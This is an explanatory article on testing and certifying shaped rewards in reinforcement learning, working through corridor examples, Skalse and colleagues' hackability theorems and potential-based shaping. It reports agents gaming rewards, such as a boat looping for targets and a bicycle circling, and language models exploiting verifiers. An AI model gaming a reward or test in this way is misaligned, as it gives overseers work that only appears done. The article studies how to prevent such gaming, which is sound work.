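# Testing and certifying shaped rewards so that reinforcement learning agents cannot exploit them

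## What is reward shaping, and how can an agent exploit it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Reward shaping means adding extra reward to the task, usually for signs of progress, so that the agent learns faster. Roboticists were already using it in the 1990s, and engineers now use it to train language models. The agent learns to collect whatever reward it gets, so a badly chosen addition can teach it to gather the extra reward and neglect the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. They have proposed checking additions before or during training with mathematical proofs, calculations on the environment, trial runs, deliberate attacks and monitoring. Nobody has yet combined these into one accepted certificate of safety.

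### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in some state, which for a bicycle might be how far it leans and how far the handlebars have turned. The agent picks an action, the environment moves it to a new state (possibly with some randomness), and a reward arrives. A policy, π for short, is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. Later rewards normally count for less than earlier ones: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards,

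J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

and learning is a search for a policy with a high J.

J can also be calculated from a policy's visit counts. The visit count for a state and action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with a visit after t steps weighted by γᵗ. J is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the expected reward for that action in that state. It is therefore linear in the visit counts, which makes many exact calculations possible.

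The designer begins with a task reward R, the written rule that defines success. Klassen (2016), in the seminar slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, writes the shaped reward as R′ = R + F, where the shaping reward F may depend on the current state, the action and the next state. The agent trains on R′, but the designer still wants a policy that does well on R.

### Why designers add reward

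Many task rewards are sparse, meaning the agent gets no reward at almost every step and learns only at the end how well it did. If the only reward is at a distant goal, an untrained agent that acts at random may almost never reach it, and then it has nothing to learn from.

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), used a simulated bicycle to explain why it is difficult to learn from sparse rewards. The agent turns the handlebars slightly back and forth until the bicycle falls over. It receives a penalty only then, and it is very hard to tell which turns caused the fall. This penalty was the agent's only signal, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could balance. Randløv attributed the slow learning partly to the sparse evaluation, but she also saw a large practical advantage in it. The trainer only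 has to specify which states are good and which to avoid, and doesn't need to know the right actions. Shaping gives up some of that advantage, because the designer must also judge how the agent should reach the goal, and that judgment can be wrong.

Language models fit the same scheme. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one). The reward is typically zero until the answer is complete. The answer then gets a single score, perhaps from a verifier, such as a test suite that runs the model's code, or from a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements. Yang and colleagues note that a score at the end can be a weak learning signal, and they describe shaping as a way to make it denser.

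Reward shaping doesn't always help, even when no agent exploits it. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) tested several reward formulations on benchmarks from a 2023 planning competition, keeping the learning algorithm and model architecture fixed. The commonly used shapings did not consistently beat sparse rewards. A designer with several candidate shapings therefore needs to check whether each one speeds up learning, as well as whether the agent can exploit it.

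### A bicycle that went in circles

The best-known early failure comes from the same bicycle project. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted their agent to balance and then drive to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected the reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal, then drove away without being punished. Circles of a certain radius are also very stable on a bicycle, so this behaviour helped the agent stay upright.

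In an example from Klassen's slides, a bicycle moves along a row of states and receives a reward of −1 for every step and 100 at the goal, with no discounting. If a shaping reward of 3 is added for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and enough repetitions earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" of this sort to shaping that is not potential-based, which roughly means shaping that does not subtract as much for moving back as it added for moving forward.

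Like bonuses for progress towards a goal, bonuses studied in curiosity research can misfire. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes two cases. An agent rewarded for correctly predicting what it will see next may sit in front of a blank wall forever. An agent rewarded for surprise instead can get stuck watching a television that changes channels at random.

### The corridor

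A smaller example has the same fault as the bicycle example and is simple enough to calculate exactly. An agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor made up of cell 0, cell 1 and a goal. At each step it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring place. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode (one run of the task). The discount factor γ is 0.9. Hoping to speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each step towards the goal.

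Going straight to the goal now returns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. Moving back and forth between the two cells earns the bonus on every second step and never ends the episode, so it returns 0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63.

| Behaviour from cell 0 | Task return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in cell 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to cell 1 and stay there | 0 | 0.5 |
| Move back and forth for ever | 0 | 2.63 |
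| Go straight to the goal | 0.9 | 1.85 |

These four rows cover every deterministic policy, and in a finite task like this one, some deterministic policy is always optimal. So the back-and-forth policy is optimal for the shaped reward, even though it earns nothing on the task. From cell 1, one step from the goal, the agent turns back because doing so is worth 0.9 × 2.63 = 2.37, while stepping to the goal is worth 1.5. The visit counts show that the extra reward comes from repeatedly stepping forward out of cell 0, which the looping agent does a discounted 5.26 times and the agent that goes straight to the goal does once. A better learning algorithm won't help, since it will only find the loop more reliably.

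The size of the bonus matters, but a designer could not judge by eye what size is safe. With a bonus of b, looping returns b/0.19 and the straight walk returns 0.9 + 1.9b, so looping returns more once b exceeds about 0.27. That limit depends heavily on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, distant rewards count for much more, and a bonus of just over 0.02 is enough to make looping the better choice.

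### Two gaps

In the corridor, the shaped reward conflicts with the task reward, and we can prove this from the written numbers alone. Lidayan and colleagues call this case "reward hacking", in which an agent settles on behaviour that maximises the composite reward to the detriment of the real one.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a different failure, in which an objective function has a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its example is an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded for an office free of messes and might disable its own vision so that it won't find any. Here the task reward itself, without any shaping, differs from the intended objective, which may exist only in the designer's head.

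The corridor can have this problem too. Suppose the designer wants the agent to carry a parcel to the goal but wrote a reward of 1 just for arriving. An agent that leaves the parcel behind and walks straight to the goal collects the full task return of 0.9. Comparing R + F with R will not reveal the mistake, because neither reward depends on the parcel.

It is sometimes unclear which gap a failure belongs to. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it still scored 20 percent more than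 human players. Clark and Amodei present this as a wrongly specified reward, since they had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) instead uses the same game as an example of poorly designed reward shaping.

Both readings are defensible, depending on how the designer defines R. If R rewards finishing the race, then the points for targets are a shaping reward F, and comparing R + F with R reveals the boat's exploit in the lagoon. If R is the game's own score, F is zero and the two rewards are identical, so the comparison reveals no problem even though the boat behaves the same way. Most proposed checks address only the gap between the shaped reward and the task reward, so a designer who has written the wrong R can pass them and still get an agent that behaves like the boat.

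A language model that learns to cheat a verifier might also misbehave outside that task. Anthropic has studied, in a controlled setting, how gaming a specification can in principle lead to more concerning behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found some misaligned behaviours in models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward, but all of these models scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation. The misbehaviour therefore spread only to a limited extent, and the models tested (versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini) are now old.

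### Certificates and tests

A certificate is a proof, under stated assumptions, that an agent cannot exploit a shaped reward, given a specific definition of "exploit". Passing a test is evidence that the agent cannot exploit the reward, but does not prove it.

If the bonus in the same corridor is cut to 0.2, looping returns 0.2/0.19 = 1.05, waiting in cell 1 returns 0.2, and going straight to the goal returns 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28. The only other deterministic policy, staying in cell 0, returns 0. This comparison is a small certificate that the best policy for the shaped reward also reaches the goal as fast as possible.

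Now suppose that a designer keeps the bonus at 0.5 and tests it by running each behaviour for ten steps and adding up the rewards, instead of working out the infinite sum. Looping earns 1.71 and the straight walk earns 1.85, so the bonus passes the test. On the eleventh step, however, the looping agent collects its sixth bonus and its total rises to 1.89, more than the straight walk earns. The ten-step totals were correct, but training can run for longer than ten steps.

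Tests can still be very useful, especially when a reward fails them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues wrote eight simple sanity checks and applied them to reward functions from earlier research on self-driving cars. Almost all of the functions had flaws. When a check fails, the designer learns of a specific fault to repair, but a reward that passes all eight may still have a fault that the checks don't cover. To support their own method, Lidayan and colleagues prove that bonuses of a certain form cannot be hacked, and they also train an agent with such a bonus in Mountain Car, a standard control problem. The proof holds for every task that meets its conditions, while the training run is evidence only about Mountain Car.

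A proof's guarantee can fail when its assumptions don't hold. The certificate for a bonus of 0.2 assumed γ = 0.9. If an engineer later trains the agent with γ = 0.99, looping returns about 10.05 and the straight walk only about 1.39, so the certificate no longer holds.

The words "in a stated sense" matter too, because the proof for the 0.2 bonus covers only the best policy, and an agent in the middle of training doesn't have the best policy. Such an agent might go to cell 1 and stay there, with a one in ten chance of moving on to the goal at each step. Its shaped return would be 0.77 and its task return 0.47. If it switched to looping, its shaped return would rise to 1.05 while its task return fell to zero.

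## Can any shaping be safe for all policies?

The certificate for the corridor's 0.2 bonus covers only the best policy. A designer might want a broader guarantee that no change of policy raises shaped return while lowering task return. If the agent may act at random, a useful shaping can meet this condition only by leaving the ranking of all policies unchanged.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this condition into a formal definition. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

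J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable on a set of policies if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ in the set increases expected return under R₁ but decreases it under R₂. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. They can be unhackable even if one reward ranks two policies differently and the other ranks them equally, because the definition requires a strict increase and a strict decrease. For shaping, R₁ is the shaped reward R + F and R₂ is the task reward R.

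Skalse and colleagues chose a definition that ignores how the agent learns, because nobody understands deep reinforcement learning well enough to predict which policies a training run will pass through.

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the return is the sum of the values of the rooms the robot cleans. The designer trains the robot on a simpler reward than the one that matters.

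| Task reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Training reward | Hackable? | Choices in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone (task 1, training 1); bedroom and kitchen (task 2, training 0) |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom (task 2.5, training 2); kitchen alone (task 3, training 1) |

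A designer can safely leave the kitchen out of the reward, but not both the kitchen and the bedroom. Treating the rooms as equal becomes harmful when the kitchen's value rises from 2 to 3. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details a designer may drop. The only general test is to check that the simplified reward and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite order.

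The pair of rewards in the first row of the table is unhackable only if the robot's policy must be deterministic. If the robot can also choose at random, the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both the task reward and the training reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic with probability one half, earns 1.5 under the task reward but 0.5 under the training reward. The task reward therefore ranks the second policy higher, while the training reward ranks the first higher.

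### Why random policies leave so little room

The corridor shows what goes wrong. Let T be a policy's task return and N its discounted number of forward steps. Both are found by adding up visit counts, and with a bonus of b per forward step, the shaped return is T + bN. Each policy can be plotted as a point (N, T). Staying in cell 0 is at (0, 0), moving to cell 1 and staying there is at (1, 0), looping is at (5.26, 0), and the straight walk is at (1.9, 0.9). Policies that randomize their actions fill the triangle between these points.

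On this chart, policies with equal task return lie on a horizontal line, and policies with equal shaped return lie on a line that falls by b for every unit to the right. The two lines through any policy inside the triangle therefore cross, and the wedge between them to the right of that policy contains policies with a higher shaped return but a lower task return. One such policy lies slightly to the right and lower by half as much as the sloping line falls over that distance.

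Shrinking the bonus reduces the number of policies that the shaped reward ranks in the wrong order, but some remain however small the bonus is. For example, with a bonus of only 0.01, an agent that waits in cell 0 and sets off for the goal with probability 1/200 at each step has a shaped return of 0.044 and a task return of 0.043. Looping has a higher shaped return, 0.053, but a task return of zero.

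Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues extends this to every environment with finitely many states and actions, more than one action, and no unreachable states. It covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable pair of rewards must either be equivalent, which means they put all the policies in the same order, or include a trivial reward, which gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.

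The proof has three steps.

1. Write each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. If a policy gives every action some chance in every state, its visit counts determine it completely: dividing the count for an action by the total for the state gives back the probability. Small changes to such a policy therefore move its point in every direction that the environment permits.
2. Return is linear in the visit counts, so the points that match a given policy's return form a flat slice, like the lines on the corridor's chart. If the slices for R₁ and R₂ cross at that policy, some nearby policy has a higher J₁ and a lower J₂, and the pair is hackable.
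3. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same slices. The two returns must also rise in the same direction across them, or the rewards would disagree everywhere. Because the returns are linear, the slices keep the same direction throughout the space of visit counts, so the agreement near one policy extends to the whole set.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper mainly about agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, proves the same theorem in a different way. At any policy, the return under each reward has a direction in which small changes to the action probabilities raise it fastest. Unless those two directions agree, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree at every policy, the two rewards rank all policies alike. Many learning algorithms improve a policy through such small changes, so the returns can disagree without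 a large change in behaviour.

### Restricting the policies to good ones

Theorem 1 still applies if a designer excludes clumsy or very random policies on the grounds that a competent agent won't keep them. Skalse and colleagues considered two such restrictions. One keeps only policies whose return is within some margin ε of the best, and the other keeps only policies that strongly favour one action in every state. However small the margin, both restrictions leave room for small changes in every direction, which is why the theorem still holds.

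Two good agents in the corridor with a bonus of 0.2 illustrate this. One hesitates in cell 0 one time in ten and otherwise walks to the goal. The other never hesitates but turns back from cell 1 one time in ten.

| Agent | Shaped return | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitates in cell 0 | 1.266 | 0.890 |
| Turns back from cell 1 | 1.275 | 0.881 |
| Walks straight to the goal | 1.280 | 0.900 |

Both imperfect agents are within 0.02 of the best return under either reward, and both choose the right action at least nine times in ten, but the shaped reward ranks them in the wrong order. This counts as a failure under the definition, although the loss is only 0.009 and hardly anyone would call it one.

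### What the designer may still add

A shaping that is safe for all policies must therefore leave their order unchanged, unless it cancels the task reward and gives every policy the same return, in which case an agent can learn nothing from it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, in a given environment, two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if a combination of three changes turns one into the other.

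The designer may multiply the reward by a positive constant, but this gives no extra guidance because the reward is still zero at almost every step. The designer may also move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. This changes nothing when each action has only one outcome, as in the corridor.

Potential-based shaping is the remaining option, and the main one of practical interest. It changes when the reward arrives, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so their order stays the same. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Ng, Harada and Russell had already noticed in 1999 that their result about optimal policies extended easily to all policies.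 This kind of shaping can still help an agent learn faster by giving it reward earlier, but a designer who wants the guarantee can't add every bonus that looks sensible.

### Keeping only the best policy

The designer has more freedom if only the best policies must stay the same. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the designer may pick any new value for each state, then choose any rewards under which the originally optimal actions in that state achieve exactly that value and all other actions achieve less.

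A bonus of 0.2 in the corridor passes this test. The new values are 1.28 in cell 0 and 1.2 in cell 1. In cell 1, stepping to the goal gives 1.2, while turning back gives 0.9 × 1.28 = 1.15 and staying gives 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. In cell 0, stepping forward gives 1.28 and staying gives 1.15.

That guarantee is much weaker than a fixed order, because looping can still earn a higher shaped return than an agent that makes some progress on the task. An agent that stays in cell 0 with probability 0.9 at each step, and otherwise heads for the goal, has a shaped return of 0.67 and a task return of 0.47. Looping has a shaped return of 1.05 and a task return of zero.

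The waiting agent won't necessarily switch to looping. Once it reaches cell 1, stepping to the goal is worth 1.2, while turning back is worth only 0.9 × 0.67 ≈ 0.6. An algorithm that compares actions one at a time would keep the step to the goal and learn to stop waiting. The two policies make the rewards hackable, but this algorithm would not move from waiting to looping.

The extra freedom also depends on fitting the bonus to one task. Suppose a designer wants a shaping that preserves the best policies under any task reward. If the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal and must remain so when the shaping is added. The shaping must therefore give every policy the same return, so it can't change their order under any other task reward. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) treat this as one way of characterising shapings that preserve optimal policies.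 A bonus of 0.2 can give policies different returns and still preserve the best ones only because the designer has compared it with a reward of 1 at the goal.

### Finite sets of policies

Safe shaping is easier to find if the agent can choose from only finitely many policies. In the corridor, three deterministic behaviours earn nothing on the task. A bonus of 0.2 gives them different returns but still ranks them all below the straight walk. The task reward and the shaped reward never rank two of these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable on this set without being equivalent. A bonus of 0.5 is still hackable, because it ranks looping above the straight walk.

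Skalse and colleagues call the task reward here a simplification of the shaped one. A simplification may rank policies equally where the other reward ranks them differently, but it may not reverse a ranking or break a tie. Shaping usually aims for the opposite effect, which is to give an agent reasons to choose between policies that a sparse reward ranks equally.

Theorem 2 of the same paper shows that, for any reward R₁ and any finite set of policies, some other non-trivial reward is unhackable with R₁ but not equivalent to it. One can find such a reward by gradually changing R₁ into −R₁, which reverses every comparison. Before the order of any two policies can reverse, some pair that R₁ ranks differently must tie. The reward at the first such tie makes at least one pair equal and reverses none.

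The original theorem needs a small correction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, the first tie includes every policy, so the resulting reward is trivial.

Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a reward has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set of policies. Let d be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ. Let m be the number of independent directions between policies that the reward ranks equally. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when m ≤ d − 2. The published version counts the visit-count vectors themselves instead of their differences, which makes the test too lenient by one, so it accepts the same case of two policies. The idea behind the test still holds. A simplification must preserve every existing tie, and a reward with many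 varied ties may not allow another.

Skalse and colleagues used a computer to work through a small example with two states, in which each action chooses the next state. Both states are equally likely at the start, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The four deterministic policies can be strictly ordered in 24 ways, but reward functions can produce only 12 of these orders. Any reward function that ties three of the policies also ties the fourth. So even with a finite set of policies, a designer can't always find a reward function that produces the order they want.

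One of their rewards gives 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for moving from 0 to 1, 2 for moving from 1 to 0 and 1 for staying in state 1. The table compares it with a slightly different reward, which gives 1.2 for staying in state 1.

| Policy | Return if staying in 1 earns 1 | Return if staying in 1 earns 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to state 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay put | 1 | 1.2 |
| Always go to state 1 | 3 | 3.3 |
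| Always switch | 5 | 5 |
| Go to state 0, but leave it 2% of the time | 1.12 | 1.12 |

The two rewards give no conflicting rankings of the first four policies in the table. The fifth policy, which has a 2% chance of acting at random in one state, has a higher return than staying put under one reward and a lower return under the other. Even this small chance makes the pair of rewards hackable.

The finite results therefore provide little assurance about neural networks. A network policy typically outputs a probability for each action, and those probabilities vary smoothly as training adjusts the weights. If the network can represent every small change to even one policy, Theorem 1 applies.

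A small network in a large environment may not be able to represent an open set of policies, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets with no open subset, only some of which allow a simplification. So their proof doesn't show that every shaping is hackable for every network, but a designer can't assume that a shaping is safe just because the theorem doesn't apply.

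Forcing the network to act deterministically makes the set of possible policies finite, but still far too large to check one by one. With 100 states and four actions in each, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰. Theorem 2 also proves only that some unhackable reward exists. That reward may not be the designer's candidate, and it may not help the agent learn.

### Is the definition too strict?

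Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". Their main objection is that it treats both directions of disagreement between the training and task rewards alike. A policy with a low training return and a high task return can make the pair hackable, even if the agent would never find that policy. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its training reward for doing so is too low. Simple policies with this mismatch are more worrying, because an agent might learn one early and do well on the task, leading its designers to trust the reward, and then do worse on the task as training continues.

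They also warn that a hackable pair is far from certain to produce reward hacking. For example, if the agent is waiting in cell 0, an ordinary learner would improve it in the right direction.

They suggest two weaker versions of the definition. An approximate version would ignore a disagreement unless the two policies' task returns differ by more than some tolerance ε. This makes a practical difference in the corridor, where an agent can gain shaped return while losing task return only if its extra bonuses outweigh the loss. The discounted number of forward steps never exceeds 5.26, so a bonus of 0.01 can't offset a task loss of more than about 0.05. At γ = 0.99 the limit on forward steps is about 50, and the same bonus could offset a loss of nearly 0.5.

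*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar relaxation for learned models of the environment, counting a disagreement only if both returns differ by more than ε. Its bound also loosens as the horizon grows. With rewards between 0 and 1, a simple version allows disagreements of up to 100 times the model's error at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 times at γ = 0.99.

The probabilistic version would measure how many policies the two rewards rank differently, ideally giving more weight to those that training is likely to reach. It would fit the practical worry better, but it would require estimating those likelihoods, which the original definition was designed to avoid. Other researchers start from the policy the agent ends up with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a correlation-based definition by Laidlaw and colleagues as less strict.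 Under that definition, a reward is hackable only if its optimal policy does worse on the true reward than a chosen reference policy.

### Four guarantees

A claim that a shaping is "safe" could therefore mean several different guarantees. The table lists four, roughly from strong to weak, and applies each to the corridor with γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 0.2.

| Guarantee | Which agents it covers | Does the corridor have it? |
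|---|---|---|
| Same order of all policies | Any agent, at any point in training | No: looping outranks waiting and then walking to the goal |
| Same optimal policies | An agent that finds the best policy | Yes |
| Bounded loss near the shaped optimum | An agent that comes close to the best shaped return | Yes: the task loss is at most about four times the shortfall in shaped return |
| No loss along the path that training takes | The agent in one particular training run | It depends on the run |

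Preserving the order of policies is the only one of the four guarantees that implies the other three, provided that each step of training raises the shaped return. Preserving the optimum implies a bound on the loss near it, at least in a finite task, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. With a bonus of 0.26, for example, walking straight is still the best policy, with a shaped return of 1.394, but looping returns 1.368. An agent that stops learning 0.03 short of the optimum could therefore loop forever and earn nothing on the task. For a designer who expects imperfect training, a tight bound on the loss may be more useful than an exactly preserved optimum.

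The guarantee about the training path places the weakest requirement on the reward, because it covers only the policies that the agent passes through. A hackable shaping can satisfy it if training never moves between two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order, and stopping training early is one way to try to stay on the safe part of the path. But the path depends on the learning algorithm, the starting policy and chance. In the corridor, one run might go directly from waiting to walking straight to the goal, while another loops for a time in between. A designer can't determine the path from the reward function alone, and a safe run doesn't guarantee that the next one will be safe.

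## Which shapings can be certified from their form?

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that can't change which policies are best, whatever the environment and the task reward. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and sets the shaping reward for a step from s to s′ to

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping gives an agent a bonus for stepping to a state with a clearly higher potential and takes the bonus away if the agent steps back. A designer can recognise this form by reading the code, without running an agent or knowing how the environment behaves. The form is therefore almost enough to certify the shaping, although the proof has conditions that working code often violates.

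### Why the extra reward cancels

Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted total of shaping reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later potential cancels in the same way, so after N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. This holds on every path, so it also holds on average when the policy or the environment is random. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return from s₀ by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

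The corridor's original bonus added 0.5 for each step towards the goal and subtracted nothing for turning back. The designer can repair it by assigning potentials of 0 to cell 0, 0.5 to cell 1 and 0 to the goal. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are as follows.

| Step | Task reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in cell 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 0 to cell 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Stay in cell 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Cell 1 back to cell 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
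| Cell 1 to the goal | 1 | −0.5 |

The shaping adds 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0 on the straight walk and on each trip forward and back, however often the agent repeats the trip. Going straight therefore returns 0.9 and cycling returns 0, as they do without shaping. An agent that stops in cell 1 gains nothing either, because it gradually loses the 0.45 it got for entering, at 0.05 a step.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same result through visit counts. An agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there, allowing for discounting, so a policy's visit counts must balance. When Grześ put the potential-based form into the formula for return, this balance removed every visit count from the shaping part. The policy enters that formula only through its visit counts, so the shaping adds the same amount to the return under every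 policy.

The exact shift also helps agents that never find the best policy. Klassen points out in the slides that it preserves near-optimal policies too. An agent that falls 0.03 short of the best shaped return also falls exactly 0.03 short of the best task return, which the plain bonus of 0.26 did not guarantee.

### What the theorem says about other forms

The theorem's converse is that any shaping reward without the potential-based form changes the optimal policies for at least one combination of environment and task reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that many of these shapings are still safe under some transition dynamics, although the converse is sometimes read to mean that they are all unsafe.

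The plain bonus of 0.2 is one of these. Staying in cell 0 earns no bonus, so a potential for cell 0 would have to be 0. The forward step would then require a potential of about 0.22 in cell 1, and the step back would need a bonus of about −0.22, but its bonus is 0. The plain bonus is therefore not potential-based, even though it keeps the straight walk optimal when the goal reward is 1. If the goal reward is only 0.7, looping returns 1.05 and the straight walk returns 1.01, so the straight walk is no longer optimal. The converse proves that the bonus fails on some task, but a designer can't use it to determine whether the bonus fails on the task at hand.

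Grześ says the earlier proofs of the converse used hand-picked environments, and he uses the visit-count formula to explain the failure more generally. If F is not potential-based, the visit counts no longer cancel automatically, and the designer has to fit F to the particular transition probabilities. That can work in a small, known environment, but potential-based shaping does not require knowing those probabilities.

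### The end of an episode

The proof lets N grow without limit, but most training episodes end after finitely many steps. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) then stays in the return, and it depends on where and when the episode ends, which the agent can influence. Grześ gives the example of a state that leads to two goals. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first goal yields 1,000γ and entering the second yields 100 + 10γ. For any γ above about 0.1, the agent learns to choose the first goal, which has the lower true reward.

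The remedy is to set the potential of the final state to zero. The last shaping reward then cancels whatever remains of the agent's earlier bonuses. Setting the last shaping reward itself to zero, as Grześ once suggested, doesn't work. In the corridor, it would let the agent keep the 0.45 from its first step, and in a task with several goals, the states just before the goals could have misleading potentials.

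A common kind of bonus breaks this rule in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose the corridor's designer adds a reward of 0.2 to every step to encourage the agent to stay active. This bonus has the potential-based form, with Φ = −2 in every state including the goal, because 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. But waiting in cell 0 forever now returns 2, while walking to the goal returns 1.28. The same bonus would be harmless in a task that never ends.

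Reaching a time limit also counts as an ending. If cell 1 has a potential of 3 and every episode stops after ten steps, an agent that waits in cell 1 keeps 0.9¹⁰ × 3 = 1.05, which is more than the 0.9 for finishing. Grześ therefore requires the potential to be zero in whatever state an episode stops, even if that state keeps its usual potential in the middle of other episodes.

This assumes that the learner counts no reward after the cut-off. Some code instead adds the learner's estimate of the return that would have followed the time limit. Shaping lowers an accurate estimate by Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term, so the potential should then keep its usual value.

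As an exception, all the goals may share any one potential when γ is 1 and every policy eventually reaches a goal, because every policy then collects that potential once and in full. In Klassen's undiscounted bicycle example, the potentials rise from 0 to 3, 6 and 9 along the row, and the goal also has a potential of 9. With discounting, a shared positive potential would reward the agent for finishing sooner, and a negative one would reward delay.

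With several agents, the wrong potential at a final state can create a new equilibrium, a set of policies where no agent gains by changing only its own. Grześ describes a two-player game with outcomes worth 10, 9 and −10. Normally the first player can avoid the worst outcome by changing its opening move. If the game ends at that outcome and its potential is large enough, both players settle on it.

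### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potentials as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is possible, and Bahrpeyma sets out their conditions. If Φₜ is the potential in use at step t, the shaping reward must be

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

The potential that the code adds when the agent enters a state must equal the one it subtracts when the agent next leaves. The shaping terms then cancel as before and sum to −Φ₀(s₀), if the potentials are bounded and the final potential is zero.

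A small timing mistake can bring back the corridor's loop. Suppose the potential of cell 1 alternates between 0.5 and 0, starting at 0.5, and the code uses the current potentials for both terms. The agent steps into cell 1 while its potential is 0.5 and collects 0.45. By the time it leaves, the potential has fallen to 0, so there is no penalty for leaving. Repeating this returns 0.45/0.19 = 2.37, while the straight walk returns 1.35. With the correct pairing, the shaping adds nothing to the return of either route.

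When an algorithm learns from stored experience, the proof fails if the code keeps the old departure potential and recomputes only the arrival potential, because the terms no longer match. If the code recomputes both terms with the current potential, each version of the reward is safe by itself, but each update to the potential changes the learning problem. Bahrpeyma treats the effect of these changes on training as unresolved.

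The guarantee is also weaker if the potentials depend on the learner, for example on its current value estimates. It then applies to a larger process that includes the learner's internal state, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task. Potentials that depend on the agent's whole history need a separate analysis for the same reason.

### Potentials as starting guesses

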